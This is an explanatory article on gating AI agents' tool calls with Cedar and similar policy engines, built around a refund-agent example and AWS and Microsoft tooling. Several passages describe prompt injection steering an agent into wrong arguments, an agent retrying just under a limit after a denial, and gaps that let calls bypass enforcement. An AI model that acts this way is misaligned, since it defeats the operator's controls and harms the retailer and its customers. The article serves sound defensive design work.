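# Analyzable authorization policy languages for gating AI agents' tool calls

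## What does it mean to gate an agent's tool calls with a policy?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that query a database, send an email or move money. Gating those calls with a policy means that before each call runs, separate software checks it against written rules and allows or refuses it. The technique is much older than AI agents and comes from authorization, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what in a shared system.

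Two rule languages suited to gating tool calls are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed and released as open source, and Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent. Cedar's designers kept the language small so that software could prove things about policies written in it. Much of the published evidence on Cedar comes from Amazon's own staff, who have an interest in its success.

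### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When a tool seems useful, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." Some other program has to run the function.

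The surrounding program sends the conversation and the tool list to the model, which replies with one or more tool calls. The program runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. It repeats this loop until the model replies without a tool call. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools.

The moment between the model's reply and the function's execution is a natural place for a check. Nothing has happened yet, so a refusal leaves nothing to undo. A program can also read the request, because a detail such as a refund amount is a number in a named field rather than a phrase in a paragraph. And the model can affect the outside world only through tool calls. AWS bases its case for the check on this last point in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

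A check inside the developer's program cannot block every tool call. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, usually run on the model provider's servers, and the developer's program sees the results only after they have run.

### A refund agent, step by step

AWS illustrates its case with a customer-service agent for an online retailer. In a slightly simplified version, the agent has a tool named ProcessRefund, which takes an order number, an amount in whole dollars and the date of the order. Two Cedar policies govern it:

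```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };
```

The permit policy allows refunds under $500. The forbid policy blocks any refund on an order more than 90 days old, and a matching forbid overrides every permit. A refund of exactly $500 doesn't match the permit policy because the comparison is strict. Boundaries like this are easy to misstate in prose. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the written requirement is "$500 or less", but the policy beneath it tests for less than 500.

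Suppose that on 7 October 2026 a customer writes that a coffee machine she ordered on 1 September arrived cracked, and asks for her $450 back. The model produces this call (minus a few bookkeeping fields):

```
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "ProcessRefund",
              "arguments": { "order": "A-1047",
                             "amount": 450,
                             "orderDate": "2026-09-01" } } }
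```

The call now reaches the enforcement point, the place in the software where a call stops until the policy engine has answered. The policy engine is software that takes a request and a set of policies and returns allow or deny. It does not read the customer's message or the model's reasoning. It reads a request with four parts, which the enforcement point assembles roughly as in AWS's *Policy Overview*:

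| Part of the request | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | who asks | the user whose login token came with the call |
| Action | to do what | ProcessRefund |
| Resource | to which object | the gateway, a server that stands in front of the tools |
| Context | with what further facts | order A-1047, amount 450, order date, current time |

An attribute is a named fact that a policy can read, such as the amount. The user's identity comes from the login token, and AWS points out that the model cannot invent or alter it. The model does write the amount and the order date, which are arguments to the tool call. Under AWS's *Schema constraints*, an argument that arrives as text stays text in Cedar, so some component must convert the order date to a date value before the forbid policy can compare it as a date. In the example, the enforcement point does this.

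The engine then evaluates both policies. The permit policy matches because the amount, 450, is below 500. The forbid policy does not match because ninety days after 1 September is 30 November, which has not yet come. The engine returns allow, so the enforcement point forwards the call and the refund goes out. The model then receives the result and tells the customer.

A second customer wants a $620 refund on an order from the same day. Neither policy matches. Cedar follows default deny, the rule that a request fails unless some policy allows it, so the engine returns deny and the refund tool never receives the call. AWS's gateway sends the model an error that includes the words "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)", according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. A $450 refund on an order from 2 June would match the permit policy but still fail, because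 it would also match the forbid policy, the 90 days having run out on 31 August.

An agent can keep working after a denial. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes such an error as feedback that the model can use to correct itself and retry with different arguments. This helps when the model has mistyped a date, but after a refusal the model may also retry with a refund of $499, which the engine will evaluate as a new request.

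### Rules outside the application

The retailer could have written the same two conditions inside the refund function. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues against this practice, using the example of a to-do-list application. Its function for fetching a list begins with four nested tests for whether the user is an administrator, the owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer who drops one "not" or nests the tests wrongly can give strangers access to the list or lock out its owner. An auditor who wants to know whether editors can do everything readers can do must read the application's code. Adding a new type of user means editing every function with such tests. All fifteen authors did the work at Amazon, but the argument does not depend on using Cedar.

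The alternative, "policies as code", moves the authorization checks into separate policy files. The application keeps one fixed line that calls the policy engine to check whether the user may take an action, and stops if the engine denies it. People can then read, compare and change the rules without touching the application. This helps even more when an agent has dozens of tools on different services, because the refund limit would otherwise be in one codebase and the discount rules in another.

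This separation adds work, because someone has to describe the application's users, objects and actions to the engine and keep that description up to date. The language also limits which rules people can write. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that the more a policy language can express, the slower it tends to run and the harder it is to analyze.

### Prompts, fixed workflows and human approval

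Another way for a retailer to limit refunds, and the easiest, is to write a rule such as "Never refund $500 or more" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. A prompt can also carry guidance that no attribute captures, such as being patient with a customer who is plainly upset. But the model receives these instructions as text, along with everything else it reads, and can't reliably tell them apart from contrary instructions that an attacker hides in an email or product review, a technique known as prompt injection. Even without an attacker, AWS's *Agentic security* notes, the same prompt can produce a compliant response to one request and a violation on the next. In guidance covered by Help Net Security in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security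 training organization, regard default deny at the tool call as the most critical design pattern for securing agents. AWS sells such a check, and the argument here is based on design rather than measured failure rates.

A hard-coded workflow takes the decision away from the model. An ordinary program looks up the order, checks the amount and the age, and issues the refund, while the model perhaps only sorts incoming messages and drafts replies. Few designs work better for a routine process, because developers can test every path. But a fixed workflow is less flexible, and a customer who wants half the order refunded and the other half exchanged may not fit any path the developers wrote. AWS adds that the same risks return at any step where the program acts on the model's output, and a wrong order number extracted from a message will do as much damage in a fixed workflow as anywhere else.

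Human approval adds a person who can look at the photograph of the cracked machine and notice that it shows a different model, which the other controls can't do. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that someone always be able to refuse a tool call. But people are slow, and an agent that stops for approval of every $12 refund saves little work. AWS also warns of "approval fatigue", in which reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests start approving them without reading. This is plausible, though AWS gives no figure for it.

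The policy check gives the same answer to the same request every time, however persuasive the text that led to the request. It scales to any number of calls and leaves the agent free to act within the limits. But it uses only the attributes it is given, so it refuses the customer with the $620 machine even if she has an excellent case. It also enforces only the rules that somebody thought of beforehand. In practice the controls combine well. The prompt shapes ordinary behaviour, the policy sets the outer limit, and the retailer sends whatever the policy refuses to a supervisor. Rittenhouse and Johnson also want a person to decide on high-impact actions, however confident the system is.

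### Two tools for proving things

A policy language like Cedar differs from an `if` statement in Python because two types of software can prove properties of its policies.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings, sets and similar data can be made true. To show that the refund policies never allow $500 or more, an analyst has the solver search for a request where the amount is below 500, the order is not past its 90 days, and the amount is at least 500. No number is both below 500 and at least 500, so the solver reports that the formula has no solution. This result covers every possible request, which no amount of testing could do. If a solution exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample, a concrete case in which the property fails. For example, if the analyst checks whether the policies ever allow an amount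 below zero, the solver can return a refund of −$20 on a recent order. The permit policy does not exclude this request, which might charge the customer, depending on the payment system.

With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person writes precise definitions, states a theorem about them and supplies the steps of a proof, often with automated help. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows. This takes far more labour than querying a solver, but the theorem can be about the language as a whole, whereas a solver's query concerns particular policies. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar in Lean and proved general facts about it, for example that no request succeeds unless some permit policy allows it, whatever the policies are. The production engine is a separate program written in Rust. The team compared it with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, which is good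 evidence that the two agree but not a proof.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Statements about "verified" agent controls can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

*The engine is correct.* For any policies and any request, the engine returns the decision that the language's definition prescribes. The Lean proofs and the random tests address this claim. An engine can be correct even if the policies are bad, as when a retailer's only policy permits every refund to everyone.

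The two refund policies allow no request for $500 or more. A solver can check whether this property holds, and its answer is as certain as the translation of the policies into a formula. In a running system, the property also depends on the policy engine, because a faulty engine might allow a request that the policies forbid. A solver can't determine whether $500 was a sensible limit, since that is a business judgement.

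The claim that the agent is safe concerns what happens in the world, and proofs about the engine and the policy cover only part of that. The two policies would still let the refund agent pay a fraudster $450 forty times. The agent could put a false order date into the call, and the forbid policy would check that false date. If the retailer has also given the agent a store-credit tool that bypasses the enforcement point, the refund limit does not apply to that tool. AWS advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. For the refund agent, that includes every refund under $500 that the rules let through, including undeserved ones.

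## Where is the check made, and what must it trust?

A false order date can get a refund past the forbid policy, and a store-credit tool can bypass the enforcement point. Both problems depend on where developers put the check and where it gets its facts. Developers can put the check on a gateway between the agent and its tools, inside the agent's own program, or around each of a script's file and network operations. Amazon has built a Cedar-based check for each position, and most of the evidence about these checks comes from Amazon's own documentation.

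### At a gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. Its gateway presents a company's internal functions and web services to the agent as MCP tools, all at one address. AgentCore Policy checks each tool call against the company's policies before the gateway forwards it. Because the check runs outside the agent's program, the company can apply the same policies to agents built in any framework, and a bug in an agent's code can't turn the check off.

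Policies need a schema, a declaration of the types of principals, resources, actions and attributes that they may mention. AgentCore generates one from the descriptions that MCP tools publish. An open-source generator from the Cedar project (2025) does the same for other systems. It takes the tool descriptions and a short hand-written file that names the types of user and resource, then turns each tool into an action and each argument into a typed field. Suppose the refund tool also accepts an optional reason. The generated declaration of its arguments would look like this:

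```
type ProcessRefundInput = {
  "amount": Long,
  "order": String,
  "orderDate": String,
  "reason"?: String
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers, and the question mark shows that an argument is optional. With this schema, Cedar can reject a policy before it goes into use if the policy misspells `amount` or compares it with text.

The gateway also hides tools that the user has no way to call successfully. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway has the user's identity but not the arguments of any future call. It therefore uses partial evaluation, which decides as much as the available facts allow. ProcessRefund stays on the list because some amounts would satisfy the permit policy. If only managers may delete customer records and this user is not a manager, no arguments could make the policy allow the call, so the gateway leaves the deletion tool out. A call to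 a listed tool can still fail.

An agent can try to call a tool that has been hidden from it, since the model can guess a likely name or pick one up from a document. AWS's claim that an agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore too strong. The protection comes from the check on the call itself, which would still block the attempt. Hiding tools mainly reduces pointless calls.

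AgentCore Policy evaluates only tools, although MCP servers can also offer prompts (ready-made instructions) and resources (data such as files). According to AWS, the gateway always allows requests for prompts and resources. A retailer that publishes its order histories as MCP resources therefore can't use these policies to limit who reads them.

### Inside the agent's process

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a handler for Strands, an open-source library for building agents, also from AWS. The handler evaluates Cedar policies in the agent's process, just before a tool runs. This suits tools that are ordinary functions in the same program, because calls to them don't pass through a gateway.

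The customer's $450 request turns into a slightly different Cedar request in each place. Here she has the made-up user ID `cust-22`, and the gateway lists the tool under the made-up group name `RefundTool`:

| Part of the request | AgentCore gateway | Strands handler |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | `AgentCore::OAuthUser::"cust-22"`, from the login token | `User::"cust-22"`, from data that the application passes in |
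| Action | `AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___ProcessRefund"` | `Action::"ProcessRefund"` |
| Resource | the gateway's own identifier | always `Resource::"agent"` |
| Context: tool arguments | order A-1047, amount 450, order date | the same |
| Context: other facts | current time | current hour, number of earlier calls, fields that the developer adds |

The permit policy works in both places once the developer adjusts the action's name, but the 90-day forbid policy does not. The Strands request contains the current hour but not the `context.system.now` value that the policy reads, and the order date arrives as text. Since the handler denies any call that causes an evaluation error, it should refuse every refund if the developer copies the policy unchanged. To fix this, the developer has to supply the current date and convert both dates to a form Cedar can compare.

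In both systems, the resource is the same for every refund. Order A-1047 appears as text in the context, not as an object with an owner that a policy could look up, so the engine cannot check whether the order belongs to the customer who is asking. That check has to happen elsewhere, usually in the refund service. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes one arrangement in which the agent's requests carry the user's verified identity to the services behind it, and each service returns only the records that this user may see.

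An in-process check can be bypassed if other code in the same process is able to call the tool's function directly. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a similar limit in a related product, which controls an agent's access to files, networks and credentials and is called "a mediation layer, not a hardened sandbox". *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026) adds an enforcement point to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, immediately before tool execution. The enforcement point sends each request to an external Cedar service for the decision. This keeps the policies out of the agent's program, but the code that enforces the decision still runs inside it.

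### Around each system operation

Some agents write scripts instead of calling narrow tools. A policy on a general "run script" tool has little information to check, since the relevant details are all in the script's text. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, an open-source program that runs such scripts and checks every operation they attempt on the host computer. The scripts are written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files, networks or processes. A script can reach them only through functions that Rex supplies, and each function evaluates a Cedar policy before it makes the underlying system call.

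In AWS's demonstration, the policy lets a script open and read files. The script tries to write a short file and then read it back. Rex blocks the write and returns an error that names the action and the file. Once the user adds the actions "create" and "write" to the policy, the same script succeeds.

Trusted Remote Execution's *AI Agent Sandbox* explains that Rex applies the same policy whether a person or a model wrote the script. In one setup from Trusted Remote Execution, the service owner embeds the policy in the command that starts Rex. The caller supplies only the script and can't change the policy.

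This position gives the finest control over a computer but the least over business rules. A refund would appear here as a network request to a payment service, with the amount somewhere inside the message, so the $500 limit would be hard to write. A denial can also leave a script partly executed, because when Rex blocks the fourth of five steps, the first three have already taken effect.

### Who supplies the attributes?

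The login token that the gateway reads is a JSON Web Token, a signed record of who the customer is. According to AWS, AgentCore verifies the signature before the request reaches the agent. The token holds a user ID and other claims, such as a customer tier, which become tags on the principal. The signature prevents the model from altering any of them. The model also doesn't write `context.system.now`, which AWS's *Policy authoring guide* describes as wall-clock time.

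The model writes every tool argument, but a wrong value does more harm in some arguments than in others. The refund tool pays out whatever amount is in the call. If the model writes $450 when the customer asked for $620, she gets $450, which is within the limit. The order date only describes the order, so writing a different date doesn't change the order's age.

So a policy can reliably limit an argument that determines what the tool does. When an argument reports a fact, the application should look the fact up, in this case by fetching the order date from the retailer's records. AWS's example bulk-discount policy has the same weakness, because it excludes limited editions by reading a list of product types in the tool call. If the model leaves "limited_edition" off that list, the discount goes through unless the tool checks the products.

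In Strands, the developer writes a function, the principal resolver, that identifies the user to the handler. It typically reads a user ID that the application passes in, so the application must already have authenticated the user. If the developer supplies no resolver, every user gets the default principal, `User::"anonymous"`.

### What a verdict depends on

The engine's decision constrains the agent only if five assumptions hold. Analyzing the policies can't establish these assumptions, because none of them is a property of the policies.

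Every call has to pass the check, but a gateway checks only the traffic that developers route through it. If the agent also holds a password for the payment service, it can issue refunds that no policy has evaluated. The usual remedy is to remove the other routes. AWS explains that AgentCore's gateway can use its own credentials for each tool, so the agent doesn't need any. Network rules can also block direct connections. Rex uses the scripting language to close the other routes, but an agent that also has an ordinary command line can use that instead.

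The policy engine must get the user's identity from a source other than the arguments the model writes. Suppose ProcessRefund took a customer number as an argument and a policy granted refunds according to that customer's tier. An instruction hidden in a product review could lead the model to enter someone else's number, and the engine would then evaluate the wrong person's rights. Even without an attacker, the engine can check the wrong identity if the token identifies the agent instead of the customer. In the refund example in AWS's policy overview, the token belongs to a user named "refund-agent". A policy based on that identity can cap the refund amount, but it can't stop the agent from acting on one customer's orders in a conversation with another.

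The mapping from the call to the attributes must give each attribute the meaning the policy's author expects. The schema declares that the refund amount is a whole number, but not whether it is in dollars or cents. If the author sets a limit of 50,000, meaning cents, and the tool uses dollars, the policy allows a refund of $49,999 and type checking doesn't catch the mistake.

Inconsistent names cause similar problems. The Strands Agents documentation advises developers to list the environments where a tool may run, because a rule that blocks only "production" won't block a tool in a system that reports its environment as "prod". The documentation is also ambiguous about the call count. It defines this as the number of successful calls so far, so the condition `call_count < 5` would allow five emails, but according to a comment beside the example, the fifth is denied. It would be worth testing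 this limit before relying on it.

The tool has to execute the request that the engine evaluated. On a file system, a script may pass a check for a harmless file, and another program may then point the same name to a different file. Rex reduces this risk by using file descriptors, which are handles on a particular open file, instead of names where possible, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch*. The refund agent has the same problem if the engine approves $450 but a component behind the gateway converts the amount into another currency, or the tool ignores the amount and refunds the whole order.

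Finally, the system has to deny a call when it can't complete the check. If calls go ahead when the engine crashes, a policy file is missing or a lookup times out, the outage removes the refund limit without customers noticing. An AgentCore policy engine with no policies denies everything. The Strands handler always denies a call when the Cedar engine fails. When the developer's own code for finding the user or adding session data fails, the handler stops with an error by default, but the developer can choose to deny the call or let it proceed instead. Denying calls also stops every legitimate refund while a lookup is broken. Even so, letting calls proceed is hard to defend for refunds, though it may be reasonable for a tool that only searches a public catalogue.

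### What the agent receives after a denial

The gateway returns a denial to the model in the same form as a tool's output. An allowed call returns the tool's result with an error flag set to false, while a denied call sets the flag to true and returns text that begins with an authorization error and the words "Tool Execution Denied". Strands also returns an explanation to the agent. In Rex, the script receives an access-denied exception, which the agent can read before it writes another script.

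The wording of a denial affects what the agent does next. An agent that receives only "error" may repeat the same call several times, while one that receives "denied by policy" can tell the customer that a supervisor has to decide. A detailed explanation also helps an attacker who is steering the agent find the limits by trial and error, though that matters little if the limits are sound.

### Trying out a policy without enforcing it

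A new policy can block legitimate work, and its author may not find out until customers complain. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to find out earlier by having the engine evaluate the policy on real requests and record the result, but leave it out of the decision. Suppose the retailer is considering a policy that forbids refunds of $300 or more. It adds the policy in log-only mode and waits two weeks. AWS reports the number of "decision flips", which are requests that the new policy would have decided differently. In this case they are the refunds from $300 to $499 that the existing policies allowed. If the number is tolerable, the retailer makes the policy active.

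The count covers only requests that customers made during the trial. AWS also evaluates each log-only policy separately, so the counts can be misleading when two new policies are meant to work together. If the retailer tests a permit policy that raises the limit to $1,000 alongside a forbid policy for gift orders of $500 or more, the forbid policy will show no flips, because the active policies already deny those refunds. The forbid policy would change decisions only once the permit policy was active.

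AWS uses the same name for a setting on the whole engine, which is easy to confuse with this one. When the engine is in log-only mode, the gateway ignores every decision, so even an active forbid policy doesn't block calls. A retailer that forgets to switch the setting back gets no protection from its policies, even if the set is complete. The mistake may not be visible in the ordinary logs. In a December 2025 test, Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* found no visible difference between allowed and denied calls in the gateway's log entries. AWS directs users to traces and metrics for this information.

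### What Microsoft's toolkit adds

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents seven open-source packages that attach to existing agent frameworks. The toolkit's policy engine accepts rules written in Cedar, Rego or YAML. Its per-call check resembles the Strands handler, and most of what the toolkit adds is outside that check.

Microsoft explains that the toolkit scans a tool's description before a model receives it, checking for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of trusted tools. Schema generation doesn't address this risk, because a generator uses the description as given. The toolkit also inspects what tools send back, gives each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, and keeps an audit log in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so that later tampering can be detected. Unlike a policy on a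 refund amount, the scans look for signs of an attack, and an attacker may find wording that they miss.

Microsoft's newer module, the Agent Control Specification, extends the checks beyond the tool call. It defines eight points at which a policy can intervene, including when the user's message arrives, before the model runs and when a tool returns its output. A policy can return "warn" or "escalate" as well as allow or deny, so the $620 refund could go to a supervisor without a separate mechanism. The agent's host program must supply all the facts about the session, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. If the host leaves out an earlier refund, the policy evaluates an incomplete history.

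Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, without the isolation that an operating system's kernel provides. It also says the toolkit doesn't detect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, or a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls. Microsoft's launch announcement, however, compares the policy engine to an operating system's kernel and describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on a widely used list from OWASP, a security non-profit. The advertised evaluation time of under 0.1 milliseconds is for the policy engine alone. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects the full set of checks to add 5 to 50 milliseconds to each exchange.

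According to the same document, the toolkit denies a call if an error occurs during evaluation but, unlike AgentCore, allows every call if nobody has loaded any policies. A developer who installs the toolkit and forgets the policy files may see a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed" while every refund goes through. For production, Microsoft recommends strict mode, the toolkit's version of default deny.

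## How does Cedar reach a decision, and how far is its engine verified?

Default deny is an optional setting in Microsoft's toolkit, but Cedar's documentation explains that it is part of the Cedar language. It follows from a two-line decision rule, and Cedar's designers have proved several theorems about that rule.

### Evaluating the refund policies

A Cedar policy has an effect, a scope and usually some conditions. The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in parentheses, restricts which principals, actions and resources the policy covers. The conditions come last, in `when` and `unless` clauses, and can read attributes. The retailer's limit policy permits refunds under $500, and its window policy forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old.

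To evaluate a policy, the engine treats it as a single true-or-false expression. A bare `principal` or `resource` restricts nothing, so it counts as `true`. Each `when` clause goes in as written, and each `unless` clause goes in negated. The limit policy, whose scope restricts only the action, becomes:

```
true && action == Action::"ProcessRefund" && true && context.input.amount < 500
```

The engine then fills in the values from the request. For the $450 refund on the cracked coffee machine, the limit policy evaluates to true and the window policy to false. Evaluation can also end in an error, for instance when an attribute is missing.

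Next, the engine combines the results. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, states the rule as a formal definition. Let P be the policies, r the request and E the entity store, which is the data about users, groups and objects that the engine consults. Then:

```
allow(P, r, E)  ⇔  (∃ p ∈ permits(P). eval(p, r, E) = true)
                 ∧ (∀ f ∈ forbids(P). eval(f, r, E) ≠ true)
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy is true and no forbid policy is true. Otherwise, the engine denies it.

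Along with the decision, the engine returns a list of the policies that determined it. The list contains the limit policy for the $450 refund and the window policy for the order from June. For the $620 refund, the list is empty because neither policy matched. The retailer's application could use this list to refuse expired orders outright but send requests with an empty list to a supervisor.

The order of the policies doesn't affect Cedar's decision. In many firewalls, the first matching rule wins, so moving a line can open a port. A new forbid policy in Cedar can only turn allows into denials, and a new permit policy can only do the reverse. This makes changes easier to review, but policy writers sometimes forget that one matching permit policy is enough to allow a request if no forbid policy matches. If the retailer adds a permit policy for gold-tier customers without limiting the amount,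 those customers can get refunds of any size, whatever the limit policy contains.

### Roles, attributes and relations

In Cedar, principals, actions and resources are entities, which are typed objects such as `User::"cust-22"`. An entity can have attributes and any number of parents, as long as the parent links never form a loop. The operator `in` tests membership in this hierarchy, so `a in b` is true if `b` is `a` itself or one of its ancestors.

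AgentCore and Strands give every refund the same resource, so their policies can't look up the order. A retailer that calls Cedar from its own refund service can make each order a resource. Suppose order A-1047 has an `owner` attribute, which is `User::"cust-22"`, and a `handlers` attribute, which is `Team::"kitchen"`, the staff responsible for kitchen appliances. An employee named Dana belongs to `Team::"kitchen-leads"`, and that team has two parents, `Team::"kitchen"` and `Team::"supervisors"`. The retailer adds two policies:

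```
// supervisors
permit (principal in Team::"supervisors", action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 2000 };

// ownership
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
unless { resource.owner == principal || principal in resource.handlers };
```

Dana now asks for the $620 refund on the customer's behalf. The limit policy doesn't match, but the supervisors policy does, because Dana belongs to `Team::"supervisors"` through her own team. She doesn't own the order, but she is in the handlers' team, so the ownership policy doesn't apply. The order is also less than 90 days old, so the engine returns allow. If another customer, `User::"cust-31"`, asks for $450 on the same order, the limit policy matches but the ownership policy blocks the refund.

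These two policies cover the three styles of access control that Cutler and colleagues wanted the language to support. Role-based access control grants rights to members of a group, as the supervisors policy does. Attribute-based access control tests facts about the request or the objects in it, such as the amount or the owner. Relation-based access control tests a link between two entities, such as whether Dana is among the handlers of this order.

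The hierarchy also reduces the number of policies the engine has to check. Cutler and colleagues describe an index that files each policy under the principal and the resource its scope names, or under "any" where it names none. The engine looks up only the combinations that could apply to a request, pairing the principal, its ancestors or "any" with the resource, its ancestors or "any". Dana has three ancestors and the order has none, so the engine needs (3 + 2) × (0 + 2) = 10 lookups, however many policies the retailer has. In their tests this method, called slicing, made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average. Those tests stored individual permissions as templates, which are policies with blanks for the principal or the resource.

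### What the language leaves out

Cedar lacks several features that programmers expect from a language. Most of the omissions make policies more predictable.

| Left out | What a policy can use instead | What the omission buys |
|---|---|---|
| General loops | Set tests such as `contains` and `containsAll` | Every evaluation ends, and quickly |
| Side effects, such as network calls | Facts that the application supplies | The order of evaluation can't change the decision |
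| Memory of earlier requests | A count or history that the application supplies | The same request, data and policies always give the same decision |
| Null values | The `has` operator, which tests whether an attribute exists | Policies never have to handle a value that means "nothing" |
| Floating-point numbers | Whole numbers, or decimals with up to four places | Comparisons are exact |
| Regular expressions | `like`, with `*` as a wildcard | Patterns stay short and cheap to match |

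AWS's *Limitations* lists the last two as restrictions without giving reasons, so those rows give only the evident benefits. According to Cedar's documentation, a decimal must also contain a point. A retailer that works in dollars and cents can compare an amount with `decimal("500.00")`, but `decimal("500")` is an error.

The lack of loops is Cedar's most noticeable restriction. Suppose a refund call contains a list of items, each with its own price, and the retailer wants every item to cost less than $100. Cedar's published grammar has operators for testing whether a set contains given elements, but none for applying a condition to each element. The application would have to work out the highest price and pass it in as an attribute. That moves part of the rule back into application code, which an analysis of the policies can't check.

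A much smaller language than Cedar would be even easier to analyze, but it would miss most of what authorization needs. Alexander Chernov, an independent researcher, gives some evidence for this in *Brain API* (2026). He built a prototype policy engine whose rules compare a field with a fixed value, then tried to express Cedar's published example policies in it, which cover document sharing, streaming subscriptions and tax records. Only 8 of the 35 conditions fitted his rules. In 24 of the 35 policy statements, the obstacle was a comparison between two entities, such as `resource.owner == principal`. The same rules could express 28 of 49 policies from a library for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. Policies for Kubernetes mostly check the settings of a single object.

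Chernov then ran 81 requests through the part of the streaming example that he could encode and compared the results with those of Cedar's command-line tool. The two agreed on all 71 denials but only 7 of the 10 allows. Cedar had allowed the other three requests under policies with time conditions, which his rules couldn't express, so his prototype denied them. The exercise also exposed a more serious flaw in his original design, which allowed everything that no rule prohibited, so each Cedar example would have allowed every request that its forbid policies didn't cover.

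This small study is a preprint by one author, who judged for himself which conditions fitted. Cedar's team wrote the examples to show what the language can do, so they may contain more comparisons between entities than ordinary tool policies. Still, the refund policies show the same divide, since Chernov's rules could express the $500 limit but not the rule that customers get refunds only on their own orders.

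### When a policy can't be evaluated

Torlak names three sources of evaluation errors: values of the wrong type, missing entities or attributes, and arithmetic overflow. When a policy produces an error, Cedar's engine ignores it and decides using the other policies. Ignoring a permit policy is cautious because it can only lead to a denial. But a forbid policy that produces an error no longer blocks the request.

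Suppose the retailer makes the refund tool's amount optional, so that a call without an amount refunds the whole order. There are two obvious ways to write the $500 limit. The first is the existing limit policy. The second permits all refunds and then forbids the large ones:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
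when { context.input.amount >= 500 };
```

As long as every call contains an amount, the two versions enforce the same limit. They differ when the agent asks for a refund on a $620 order and leaves the amount out:

| | Limit in the permit policy | Limit in a forbid policy |
|---|---|---|
| Permit policy | error, ignored | true |
| Forbid policy | none | error, ignored |
| Decision | deny | allow |

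With the second version, the customer gets $620 back despite the $500 limit. The model only has to omit an argument, which it might do by accident or because of an instruction hidden in a message.

Cedar's documentation explains why the designers accepted this risk. They considered denying any request for which some policy produces an error, but then a mistake in the 101st policy might make an application that worked well with 100 suddenly deny everything. The danger is greatest for policies with a broad scope. A faulty policy scoped to refunds could have blocked only refunds, because evaluating the scope can never produce an error.

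The engine reports which policies produced errors, and an application can use this report to overrule the decision. The Strands handler, for example, denies any call that causes an evaluation error. Cedar itself can only skip policies that produce errors, as of version 4.11.0, though a comment in the source code mentions that the developers debated other modes. For an agent that moves money, the Strands approach seems the better choice. A retailer worried about outages could deny the request only when the policy with the error is a forbid policy, because skipping a faulty permit policy can't cause a request to be allowed.

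### Catching errors before a policy goes into use

Cedar's validator can find the missing-amount error before any agent runs. It checks policies against a schema, which for the refund service might look like this:

```
entity Team in [Team];
entity User in [Team];
entity Order { owner: User, handlers: Team };

action ProcessRefund appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Order],
  context: {
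    input: { amount?: Long, orderDate: datetime },
    system: { now: datetime }
  }
};
```

Since the question mark makes the amount optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads `context.input.amount` without first testing whether it exists. A developer who gets this message will probably add the test in the obvious place:

```
when { context.input has amount && context.input.amount >= 500 }
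```

The validator accepts this version. The operator `&&` stops as soon as its left side is false, so the engine never tries to read a missing amount and no error occurs. But if the amount is missing, the whole condition is false, the forbid policy doesn't apply, and the $620 refund still goes out. The correct repair forbids every refund unless the amount is present and small enough:

```
unless { context.input has amount && context.input.amount < 500 }
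```

So the validator removes the error, but the author still has to decide what a missing value should mean.

To check a policy, the validator goes through every action in the schema and every combination of principal and resource types that the action allows. For each combination it works out the type of the policy's expression, and the result must be a Boolean, which is the type of true-or-false values. Cutler and colleagues write the typing rules in this form:

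```
α; Γ ⊢ e : τ; ε
```

Γ gives the types of the principal, the resource and the context, and α is the set of optional attributes that earlier tests have shown to exist. Under these assumptions, the expression e has type τ, and if e is true, the attributes in ε exist. For `context.input has amount`, ε contains `context.input.amount`. The rule for `&&` adds ε to α before the validator checks the right side, so the right side may read that attribute.

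Now suppose the refund tool has an optional reason as well, and an author writes:

```
(context.input has amount || context.input has reason) && context.input.amount < 500
```

The left side is true if either attribute exists. The validator keeps only the facts that hold in both cases, and there are none, so it rejects the comparison. This is correct because a call with a reason but no amount would cause an error.

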